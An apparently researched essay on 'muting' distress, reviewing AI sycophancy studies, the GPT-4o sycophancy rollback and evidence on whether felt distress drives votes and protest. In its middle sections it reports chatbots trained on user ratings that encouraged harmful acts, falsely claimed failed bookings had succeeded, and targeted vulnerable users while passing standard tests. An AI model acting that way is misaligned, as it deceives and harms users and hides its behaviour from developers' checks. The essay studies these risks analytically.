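Developers can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, but a user's own messages may reveal what he would like to hear.

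Developers seldom train on ratings alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company also rewards replies for being correct, safe and consistent with its written rules. The reassuring reply about the tooth might therefore lose points for bad medical advice. Whether it still gets the higher total score depends on how much weight the developer gives each signal.

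### When muting scores higher than treatment

An invented example shows how a system could come to prefer muting. Suppose an AI adviser looks after people with a painful condition, and its developer trains it on how well they say they feel:

reported score = 10 − d(1 − m)

d is the severity of the condition, from 0 to 10, and m is the share of the distress that the adviser mutes, from 0 to 1. The budget covers treatment or muting, but not both.

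| | Severity (d) | Share muted (m) | Reported score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At first | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| After treatment | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| After muting | 6 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| After muting, once the condition has worsened | 9 | 0.6 | 6.4 |

Muting scores higher than treatment immediately, and still does after the untreated condition has become much worse. Even at a severity of 10, the muted score would be 6, the same as after treatment, so the reported score would never show that muting was the wrong choice.

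Muting also weakens the later incentive to treat people. Reducing severity by one point raises the score by one point when no distress is muted, but by only 0.4 when 60% of it is. The incentive to mute further grows as people get sicker, because muting another tenth of the distress adds 0.6 points when severity is 6 and 0.9 when it is 9.

The example assumes that the relief lasts, that it costs the same as treatment, and that people report only how they feel. These assumptions are often wrong. Many patients on long-term opioids were still in pain, and appetite usually returns after people stop taking semaglutide. If the adviser could mute less than a third of the distress, treatment would score higher from the start. People who discovered that their condition had worsened might also rate the adviser poorly, however comfortable they felt.

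The developer could reduce the problem by measuring the condition itself, for example with a scan. Suppose it gives a share w of the weight to a measured score of 10 − d, and the rest to the reported score. Treatment then earns 6 overall, and muting earns

7.6 − 3.6w

so treatment wins only if the scan gets more than about 44% of the weight. If the developer waits until the untreated condition has worsened to 9, muting earns 6.4 − 5.4w, and a weight of about 8% on the scan is enough. Late measurements can therefore correct the system much more easily than early ones, provided that they don't depend on how people feel. A later satisfaction survey would have the same weakness as the surveys that American hospitals used to judge pain care.

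### Models trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when its users reward the wrong things. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose developer had trained it to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

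In one task, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and who rated it highly for encouraging them. Within a few rounds it was doing so. In another, it tried to book tickets with a faulty tool. Users marked it down for mentioning the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

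The false booking is like the clinic's false report about the tooth, because the traveller will find out at the airport. A fourth task was more like the painkiller. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try the harmful activity. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this task was unrealistic.

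The researchers then made the therapy task more realistic by having most of the simulated users reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while it still advised everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Such targeting would be hard to detect, though a system that harmed only 2% of its users would not be making most people's lives worse.

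Two fixes worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

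When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it doesn't show whether the model was deceiving anyone. Still, it suggests that a developer who asked such a system to explain itself might get a reassuring answer.

These experiments used only simulated users, some of which the researchers designed to reward harm. The results show that training can produce a harmful strategy when ratings reward it, but not how many real users would reward one. The models were also small, even by 2024 standards. The largest, from Google's Gemma 2 family, had 27 billion parameters. It learned harmful behaviour too, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model.

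### The GPT-4o update

There is better evidence that real people reward flattery. Research from the AI company Anthropic, quoted in Fortune (2026), found that sycophancy was common among AI assistants and probably caused in part by people's preference for sycophantic replies. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the problem obvious to the public.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

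According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Retraining the model without the new signal would be a better test.

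OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the experts'.

The episode gives some support to the detection objection, since the problem became clear within days. But flattery is easy to see in a chatbot's replies, and users could compare them with replies from the week before. Someone whose loneliness fades over a year has no such comparison. The update also did more than calm people down. A man who is angry with his brother may give a high rating to a reply that makes him angrier, so training on satisfaction can amplify an unpleasant feeling as well as mute it.

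OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if user tests looked good. These checks should catch another obviously sycophantic model, but they might miss a chatbot that keeps a lonely man company every evening with warm, accurate and sensible replies, because no single reply would be sycophantic.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might expose flattery that people tire of, but it would not solve the problem in the invented example, where muting still scored higher than treatment after the condition had worsened.

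Developers can also study the conversations themselves. *Who's in Charge?*, whose authors include two Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user got a thumbs-up more often than average.

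In a further test, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the riskier reply. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one cluster of conversations included the phrase "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given at the time would not have recorded that regret. Still, people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and some users may want to hand over decisions. The conversations also rarely show what happened to users afterwards, such as whether they saw a doctor.

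### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people who have fallen out with someone. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum users had judged that all of these posters were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

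The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these conflicts and read an AI reply that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, people chatted with an AI about a real conflict from their past.

| Experiment | People | Increase in belief that they were right | Reduction in willingness to repair the relationship |
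|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got disapproving ones. The first group rated their replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to ask the same source again. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI clearly changed the effect on their judgement, although they trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI.

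The effect on willingness to repair was smallest in the most realistic experiment. It was also an effect on people's intentions after a single conversation, and some of those with real conflicts may have had little to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral comparison because they found that people often took a neutral reply as agreement. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much came from disapproval making them more willing.

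Critics have also questioned the human baseline. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes an exchange in *Science* in which Meng points out that people are likely to be sycophantic too, and warns that making AI less sycophantic could make it seem less empathetic. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same AI system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

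Flattering advice could act somewhat like muting. Guilt is unpleasant and pushes people to apologise. If a chatbot convinces a man that he did nothing wrong, his guilt may fade while his brother remains hurt, though his brother can still complain. But these experiments mainly measured beliefs and intentions, not guilt. Cheng and colleagues cite a more direct example, in which mindfulness meditation reduced people's guilt and their willingness to make amends.

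*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a longer experiment by Ibrahim and co-authors, who randomly assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic ones ended up less satisfied with the time they spent with others in person, and more likely to return to the chatbot. This differs from muting because they could feel that something was wrong, though they might well have blamed their friends.

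### What nobody has shown

There is now good evidence that AI models flatter people, that people often like it, and that training on ratings can make models flatter them more. But there appears to be no published case of a deployed AI system hiding a worsening illness or food shortage by muting the pain or hunger. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, likewise distinguishes between risks researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, and risks they infer from companies' incentives.

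Part of the reason may be that a chatbot can only use words. It can persuade a man that his toothache is nothing to worry about, but the tooth will still hurt. Conversation relieves loneliness and grief more easily, though the trials of companion chatbots suggest that the relief is often brief.

An AI system that could adjust people's medicines would have far more power to mute what they feel. If its developer trained it on patients' reported comfort, it would face much the same choice as the adviser in the invented example. Researchers could adapt Williams and colleagues' method to test such a system before release. They would simulate patients whose true condition the system could not see, let it choose between treatment and relief, and check which it learned to favour. If it favoured relief, they could add simulated blood test results to its training and see whether its choices changed.

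### Training on longer-term welfare

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), from Google and Google DeepMind, argue that the problem goes well beyond flattery. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training AI on what people prefer in the moment while paying too little attention to what happens to them later. Short-term ratings record benefits such as comfort, company and saved effort, because people notice those straight away, but mostly miss costs that build up over months, such as lost skills or weaker friendships.

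In a year-long study, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Such a loss may not cause any unpleasant feeling, so it can go unnoticed even when no feeling has been muted.

Denton and colleagues' account of emotional harm is closer to the slow decline. They suggest that AI could leave people "emotionally pacified" in private conversations while they become detached from what is happening to everyone else. This is a prediction about society, but the experiments they cite mostly concern individuals. They also say that training methods are only one cause of the harms they describe, and that AI companions may help people who already have some social life.

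One remedy is to reward AI systems for how people are doing months later. Developers of recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, have tried something similar. They moved from rewarding clicks towards rewarding "long-term value", but usually measured it by whether people kept using the service. People addicted to a service also keep using it, so this measure can reward the harm it should detect.

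Measuring welfare more directly would take much longer. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, roughly one every ten weeks. If it had measured how each version affected people after six months, it would typically have released two more updates before the results arrived. The results might still help with later models, but only if those models affected people in similar ways.

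It would also be hard to tell what caused any change, because people lose jobs, move house and fall in love while they are using a chatbot. Randomly assigning users to two versions of a model helps, but a trial needs nearly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily assign that many. Getting them to answer questions or have blood tests six months later would cost far more than counting thumbs-up ratings, and the people whose lives had got worst might be the least likely to reply.

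Ruan and colleagues propose a broader measure, which they call Return on Flourishing:

return on flourishing = change in flourishing / resources used

The paper defines flourishing as physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Because surveys are slow and expensive, it suggests combining them with existing data such as health records. Under its proposal, an AI system would normally be approved only if no important dimension of flourishing fell below an agreed minimum and no group suffered an unacceptable loss, however good the overall result.

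Those minimums could detect muting if the measurements don't all depend on feelings. Under physical well-being, for example, Ruan and colleagues list both self-rated pain, which a painkiller would lower, and preventable deaths, which it would not. But they have not tested the framework in practice, and they say it is not a ready-made reward function for training AI. Some of their data could also mislead a system. Fewer days of sick leave might mean that workers are healthier, or that they are taking painkillers and working while ill.

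Rewarding long-term welfare also raises the question of who decides what is good for people. A widow who asks a chatbot for comfort may not want a system that withholds it because its developer thinks she should ring her sister. Denton and colleagues recognise this danger of paternalism and note that ideas of a good life differ between cultures. What helps one person may also harm someone else, so a developer would have to decide whose welfare to count.

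Letting people set their own goals would avoid some of the paternalism. The widow could tell the chatbot in January that she wants to be seeing her friends every week by summer, and the developer could judge the chatbot's help partly by whether she was. She could still have her midnight conversations in the meantime. But she would need to be able to change the goal, and if she dropped it in May, neither she nor the developer could easily tell whether she had reconsidered or the chatbot had made her content to stay at home.

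## Does felt distress drive votes, protest and reform?

People who notice that their lives are getting worse may vote for another party, join a march, complain to family or do nothing. The detection objection is reassuring only if enough of them respond in ways that put pressure on those who could reverse the decline.

If distress drives people to act, the objection would be stronger, but muting would also be more dangerous, because a drug or chatbot that removed the feeling would remove the motive too. If people act mainly for other reasons, such as habit or what they read in the news, muting would do less harm, but their feelings would be a weaker safeguard.

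### Private comfort and public anger

Denton and colleagues argue that developers train AI too much on momentary satisfaction. They suggest that AI could weaken the "shared emotional pressure" that leads people to recognise a problem and act on it together. Public crises have often brought people together in grief, solidarity and outrage. If people take those feelings to a personal AI system, they experience them in private.

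Suppose a factory closes owing its workers pay. One worker complains at the bus stop, learns that her neighbour hasn't been paid either, and goes with him to the union. If they had both complained to chatbots instead, neither would have known about the other, and each might have thought the missing pay was a clerical error. This is a different problem from muting, because it could happen even if the chatbots did nothing to calm the workers' anger.

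Denton and colleagues present this as a risk, but their paper reviews other people's research and contains no evidence that people who confide in AI protest less. They also warn of nearly the opposite, that systems which hold users' attention by stirring up strong emotions could make the public more volatile and antagonistic. Researchers could study which is more common by following people after a local shock, such as a factory closure, and comparing how often chatbot users and similar non-users go to meetings about it.

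### Calming down after an election

The closest direct evidence concerns people who calmed themselves without AI. In *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018) studied reappraisal in six samples totaling 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters. Reappraisal means thinking about a situation differently so that it feels less bad. For example, a disappointed voter might tell herself that one presidency is short.

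People who reappraised more took or planned less political action, such as protesting, donating or contacting their representatives. On average, one standard deviation more reappraisal went with about 0.21 standard deviations less action, or 0.16 after the researchers adjusted for how liberal people were. The link is weak, and it was weakest when the researchers followed up to find out what people had actually done. Among 145 people who reported in January on their previous two months, the figure was 0.09, and the main analysis could not rule out chance as the explanation.

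People who care less about politics may find it easier to calm down and also be less likely to protest, so Ford and colleagues ran two experiments with about 300 people each. Everyone watched a two-minute news film about Donald Trump's first 100 days in office. The researchers told half to reappraise what they saw, for instance by thinking that it would look like a blip in 20 years, and told the rest to let themselves feel whatever they felt.

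| | Told to reappraise | Told to respond naturally |
|---|---:|---:|
| Negative emotion, first experiment (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 4.22 |
| Negative emotion, second experiment (1 to 7) | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Planned political action, first experiment | 16.54 | 14.94 |
| Planned political action, second experiment | 16.93 | 16.55 |

Reappraisal made people feel somewhat better, and they planned slightly more action, though chance could easily explain the increase. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that reappraisal reduces planned action by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

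Ford and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reappraisal reduces action indirectly. People told to reappraise felt less negative emotion, and people who felt less negative emotion planned less action. They suggest that something else offset this effect, perhaps that some people resented being told how to feel and became more determined to act. This account is possible, but the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the emotion. People already committed to politics may have felt worse during the film and planned more action because of that commitment, in which case calming them would not have changed their plans.

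The experiments involved only a few minutes of mild relief, so they can't show what a year of soothing conversations would do. But they are a reason not to assume that whatever calms people also makes them passive.

Some evidence covers behaviour as well as plans. Ford and colleagues cite an experiment in which people received take-it-or-leave-it offers of a share of some money. Those who reappraised accepted more unfair offers. In a related experiment, people who reappraised while making offers felt less guilty and made more unfair ones. If relief spreads through a society, it may therefore calm the people doing harm as well as those suffering it.

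Political activity can also cause distress. Walker, Son and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Cost of Political Engagement*, followed 259 Americans in two diary studies and found that people's moods swung more when they engaged with politics, and that these swings were associated with more anxiety. So when a survey finds that activists are more upset than other people, their activism may be partly the cause.

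Walker and colleagues' first study began the day after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, which set off the largest protests in American history. Over the next eight weeks, participants wrote diary entries about whatever had mattered to them in the previous two days. Only 5.5% of the entries mentioned the murder, the protests or related topics.

### Believing that the system is fair

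People can also feel better about an injustice by deciding that it is fair. The psychologist John Jost and his colleagues argue that people are motivated to see their own society as fair, a tendency they call system justification. They think it has a "palliative function" because it makes inequality less upsetting for both rich and poor.

In 2007 Cheryl Wakslak, Jost and two co-authors reported an experiment in which some people read rags-to-riches stories, which imply that anyone who works hard can succeed. Those people felt less moral outrage and were less willing to help the disadvantaged. Denton and colleagues fear a similar effect from the chatbot. But the experiment measured reactions shortly after a reading task, and psychologists have often failed to reproduce the results of experiments that rely on such small prompts.

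Most of the other evidence for the palliative function comes from surveys in which people who think their society is fair are also happier. The belief may comfort them, but happy people may also find it easier to believe society is fair.

Critics have mostly attacked other parts of the theory. Jost and his colleagues suggested that disadvantaged people sometimes defend the system more strongly than anyone else. Mark Brandt tested this in large surveys from the United States and many other countries and found little support for it. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears argue that people may support an unequal society because they hope their own group will rise within it, an explanation that doesn't require a special need to believe in the system. If they are right, people could quickly stop supporting an unfair system once they lost that hope.

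New information can also undo a comforting belief, as it did for the women in Andhra Pradesh. A cleaner who thinks her low pay is fair may change her mind when she learns that the men on her shift earn more.

### Life satisfaction and votes

Voting is an easy way for unhappy people to act. In *Is Happiness a Predictor of Election Results?*, Ward (2015) compared the results of 134 parliamentary elections in 15 European countries between 1973 and 2012 with the last available survey of life satisfaction before each vote, usually taken about four months earlier. When a country's average satisfaction was one standard deviation higher, the governing parties won about 8.5 percentage points more of the vote, even after he accounted for the economy. His later article, *Happiness and voting* (2020), reports that satisfaction explained more of the variation in governing parties' results than the usual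 economic indicators did.

The most recent British figures show a smaller effect. *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (2026), by the World Wellbeing Movement, which campaigns for governments to make wellbeing a priority, uses data from 1996 to 2025. Its headline claim is that a one-point rise in average life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, goes with a government vote share 30 percentage points higher. But the national average varies so little that one point is 6.7 standard deviations. A rise of one standard deviation goes with about 4.5 percentage points, which is still enough to decide many elections.

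These results support the detection objection, because voters seem to respond to something that economic figures don't measure. But satisfaction and votes could be linked because people are happier when their own party is in power. Two studies of British households had conflicting findings on this. *Election Outcomes and Individual Well-being* (Gray, Pickard and Munford, 2018) found that supporting the governing party made people happier, whereas *Electing Happiness* (Dolan, Metcalfe and Powdthavee, 2008) found no sign that the results of three elections affected wellbeing.

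Liberini, Proto and Redoano (2013), in *Happy Voters*, dealt with the problem partly by looking at people who did not feel close to any party. In an annual survey of more than 10,000 British people, those who were satisfied with their lives were 1.6% more likely to support the prime minister's party. The figure was 2.4% for people with no party loyalty, although they had the least reason to be pleased by who was in power. A 10% rise in family income made people only 0.18% more likely to support the government.

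### What muting would do to an election

Ward explains his results with a model of elections from the economist Timothy Besley. In the model, voters see only how their own lives are going, not what politicians do. Good politicians always serve voters. Bad ones would rather take a private benefit, r, such as favours from a lobbyist, but will serve voters if they value re-election more. Voters re-elect any politician under whom their lives have gone well.

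In Besley's model, how voters feel and how they are doing are the same thing. Muting would separate them. Suppose that when a politician fails the voters, there is a chance m that they feel fine anyway and re-elect him. If re-election is worth V to him, he now serves them only when

r ≤ (1 − m)V

because he might keep his job either way. Suppose half of all politicians are bad, V is 4, and r is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10:

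| Chance that voters feel fine after bad policy (m) | Bad politicians who serve voters | Bad politicians re-elected | Chance that a re-elected politician is good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 63% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When distress is muted, voters re-elect more bad politicians, and those politicians behave worse in office because they have less to fear. If it is muted completely, voters learn nothing from elections about whom to trust.

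If voters reward governments for how satisfied they feel, as Ward's results suggest, a government could gain votes from a drug or chatbot that made people content without improving anything else. But voters also consider what they read in newspapers, what they hear from opposition parties and their worries about their parents.

### Blaming the wrong cause

People who feel worse don't necessarily know why. Liberini and colleagues compared people whose husband or wife had died with similar people who had not been bereaved, both before and after the death. In the two years after it, the bereaved were about 8% to 10% less likely to support the government. People whose partner had died under the Conservatives also turned against the Labour government that came to power in 1997, which could hardly have been responsible. A widow would have more reason to blame the government in office when her husband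 died if poor hospital care had contributed to his death.

The widows' support for the government returned to its earlier level within three years. Liberini and colleagues point out that this fits a change in mood better than a change in what people knew, since a widow who had learned something damaging about the government would have no reason to support it again once she felt better.

In this case muting might improve people's judgement. If a pill or a griefbot eased a widow's grief, she would be less likely to punish a government for something it had not done.

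Other studies suggest that voters also reward governments for good luck. Liberini and colleagues cite Spanish research in which governments won more votes in provinces that had won the Christmas lottery. They also cite an American finding that a local college football win shortly before an election raised the incumbent party's vote share by 1.6 percentage points. Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes later argued that the football result was probably a fluke. The lottery result is easier to accept, because winners and their neighbours really were richer.

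Unhappy voters may also agree that something is wrong but choose very different remedies. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that in 2016 unhappier American counties leaned towards Donald Trump in the Republican primaries and Bernie Sanders in the Democratic ones. The unhappy people in those counties may not have been the ones who voted for either man, but the pattern fits Christiano's prediction that people in a slow decline would sense that something was wrong and support poorly targeted reform.

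If the way people used AI were making them lonelier, they might blame immigrants, their employers or their friends. Votes against the government would show that many people were unhappy, but finding the cause would take research like the comparison of American states that linked overdose deaths to OxyContin.

### Food prices and unrest

When the price of food rose sharply in 2007–08 and again in 2010–11, people protested or rioted in dozens of countries. To test whether higher prices caused the unrest, Marc Bellemare compared monthly world food prices from 1990 to 2011 with the number of news reports about food riots. Unrest could also disrupt trade and push up prices, so he used natural disasters, such as droughts and floods, to pick out price rises that unrest had not caused. He found that higher prices led to more unrest.

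The method works only if disasters affect unrest mainly through prices, but a flood might anger people in other ways. News reports are also an imperfect measure of unrest, because a riot in a capital with foreign journalists gets more coverage than one in a remote town.

These riots are only partial evidence that hunger makes people act. The poorest and hungriest people often live in the countryside, while food riots usually happen in cities. The historian E. P. Thompson argued that English crowds in the eighteenth century rioted because they thought dealers were breaking the rules of a fair market, not just because they were hungry. They often seized grain and sold it at what they considered an honest price.

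This weakens the case that muted hunger would prevent unrest. Chewing khat may dull a man's appetite, but he can still be furious about the price of bread. Bread prices are also public, so everyone at the market knows that everyone else has seen them. Loneliness has no comparable public sign, which makes it harder for lonely people to discover that they share a grievance.

Whether hunger leads to protest also depends on the type of government. Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard found that high world food prices led to more urban unrest in democracies than in autocracies, probably because people in autocracies have more to fear from protesting. People in a city without protests may therefore feel hungry but be too frightened to say so.

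Egypt and Tunisia offer some of the best support for the detection objection. People in both countries overthrew their rulers in 2011. In the years before, income per person, the official measure of success, was rising, but Gallup polls found that fewer and fewer people rated their lives highly. However, researchers noticed these two cases after the uprisings, and many unhappy countries have had no uprising. The army removed Egypt's elected president after only a year, so even a successful revolt did not bring lasting reform there.

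### Sen on elections, newspapers and famine

Amartya Sen argued that famine had never occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. He contrasted India after independence with China, where famine killed tens of millions of people between 1958 and 1961. Local officials there had exaggerated their harvests, newspapers could not contradict them, and the government continued the policies that were causing the famine. In India, newspapers reported local shortages, and opposition parties attacked the government over them, which put pressure on it because it had to win elections.

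The Chinese villagers' hunger was as strong a distress signal as there could be, but it did not stop the famine because they could neither publicise it nor remove the people responsible.

Sen also noted that a famine usually affects a small minority, whose votes would rarely be enough to bring down a government. Other people have to hear about the famine and care about it, so muting distress could do harm even among people who are not hungry. If a reader in Delhi feels sick at a photograph of a starving child, and ten minutes with a chatbot makes him feel better, he may never write to his member of parliament. Ford's participants were in much the same position, watching upsetting news about events that mostly affected other people. It is mildly encouraging that their plans barely changed when they calmed down.

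Besley and Robin Burgess tested part of Sen's argument by comparing Indian states. State governments responded to crop failures and floods with more food and relief where more people read newspapers. Newspaper readers may differ in other ways, such as education, though Besley and Burgess tried to account for this.

Sen's critics point to severe food crises under elected governments, such as those in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that these weren't full famines, or that the democracies weren't functioning well, but Sen's claim becomes less informative if any failure counts as proof that a country wasn't a proper democracy.

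Sen stressed that India was much worse at preventing ordinary malnutrition than famine. Famine is sudden and makes a dramatic story, unlike a child getting slightly too little to eat for years, even though she may be hungry every day. This counts against the detection objection, because a slow decline would resemble chronic malnutrition more than famine.

### When people are too distressed to act

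Severe distress can leave people with no energy for politics. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time and good reason to be angry, but they did not revolt, and many became resigned. They borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political organisations.

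Modern surveys mostly link dissatisfaction with lower turnout. *World Happiness Report* (2019) describes research in which people who were very satisfied with their lives were 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote than people who were not very satisfied, and notes that depressed Americans vote less. *How Wellbeing Affects Voting* reports a clear link in Latin America but none in studies that followed the same people over time in Germany and Switzerland. The German and Swiss studies are better at ruling out lasting differences between people, such as education or upbringing, so satisfaction itself may have little effect on turnout.

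The British figures show how lower turnout can blunt a protest vote. According to the World Wellbeing Movement, a fall of one standard deviation in life satisfaction goes with about 3 points lower turnout as well as 4.5 points less of the vote for the government. Suppose turnout is normally 60% and the government normally gets 40% of the vote:

| Out of every 100 adults | Before the fall | After the fall |
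|---|---:|---:|
| Vote for the government | 24.0 | 20.2 |
| Vote against it | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Do not vote | 40.0 | 43.0 |

The government loses nearly four votes per hundred adults, but its opponents gain fewer than one. Most of the change comes from people not voting. Their abstention may still remove a government, but it gives the winners little idea of what people want.

Politicians can exploit this. In *Sad Citizens* (2025), a podcast from IGCC, a University of California institute, the political scientist Christopher Ojeda discusses "suppression by depression", or making politics so dispiriting that people give up on it. Distress, as well as contentment, could then help a government stay in power.

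Relief could help people act when pain or depression has been stopping them. A woman with severe back pain may be able to stand on a picket line only because she has taken a painkiller. A man whose depression lifts may start going to union meetings again. Muting distress would be most likely to prevent action among people who are upset but still have the energy to do something about it.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. American states keep public records of who voted, though not of whom they voted for. The organisers of a large trial of a depression treatment or a companion chatbot could ask participants for permission to check those records and see whether the treated group voted more or less often. They would need thousands of people to detect a change of a few percentage points, and other measures to find out whether anyone had joined a protest.

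### Alarms for harms that nobody feels

Governments sometimes act before anyone has felt a harm. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. Nobody could feel the thinning, but two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict the chemicals responsible. It helped that a few companies made those chemicals and could develop substitutes. People were also frightened, because they had learned that less ozone means more skin cancer, so their distress came from information rather than from a harm they had felt.

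Death counts can also show that a condition is getting worse, as overdose figures eventually did in the United States. Statisticians can notice a rise in deaths without feeling the distress themselves. But somebody has to collect and publish the figures, and people have to believe them.

In April 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from a local river. Residents soon complained about its colour and smell, and some about rashes, but officials insisted that the water was safe. It was also corroding old pipes and releasing lead, which can damage a child's brain without making her feel ill. In September 2015 Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, announced that blood tests showed more young children with high levels of lead. State officials disputed her figures, then accepted them, and in October, after well over a year of complaints from residents, the city went back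 to its old supply.
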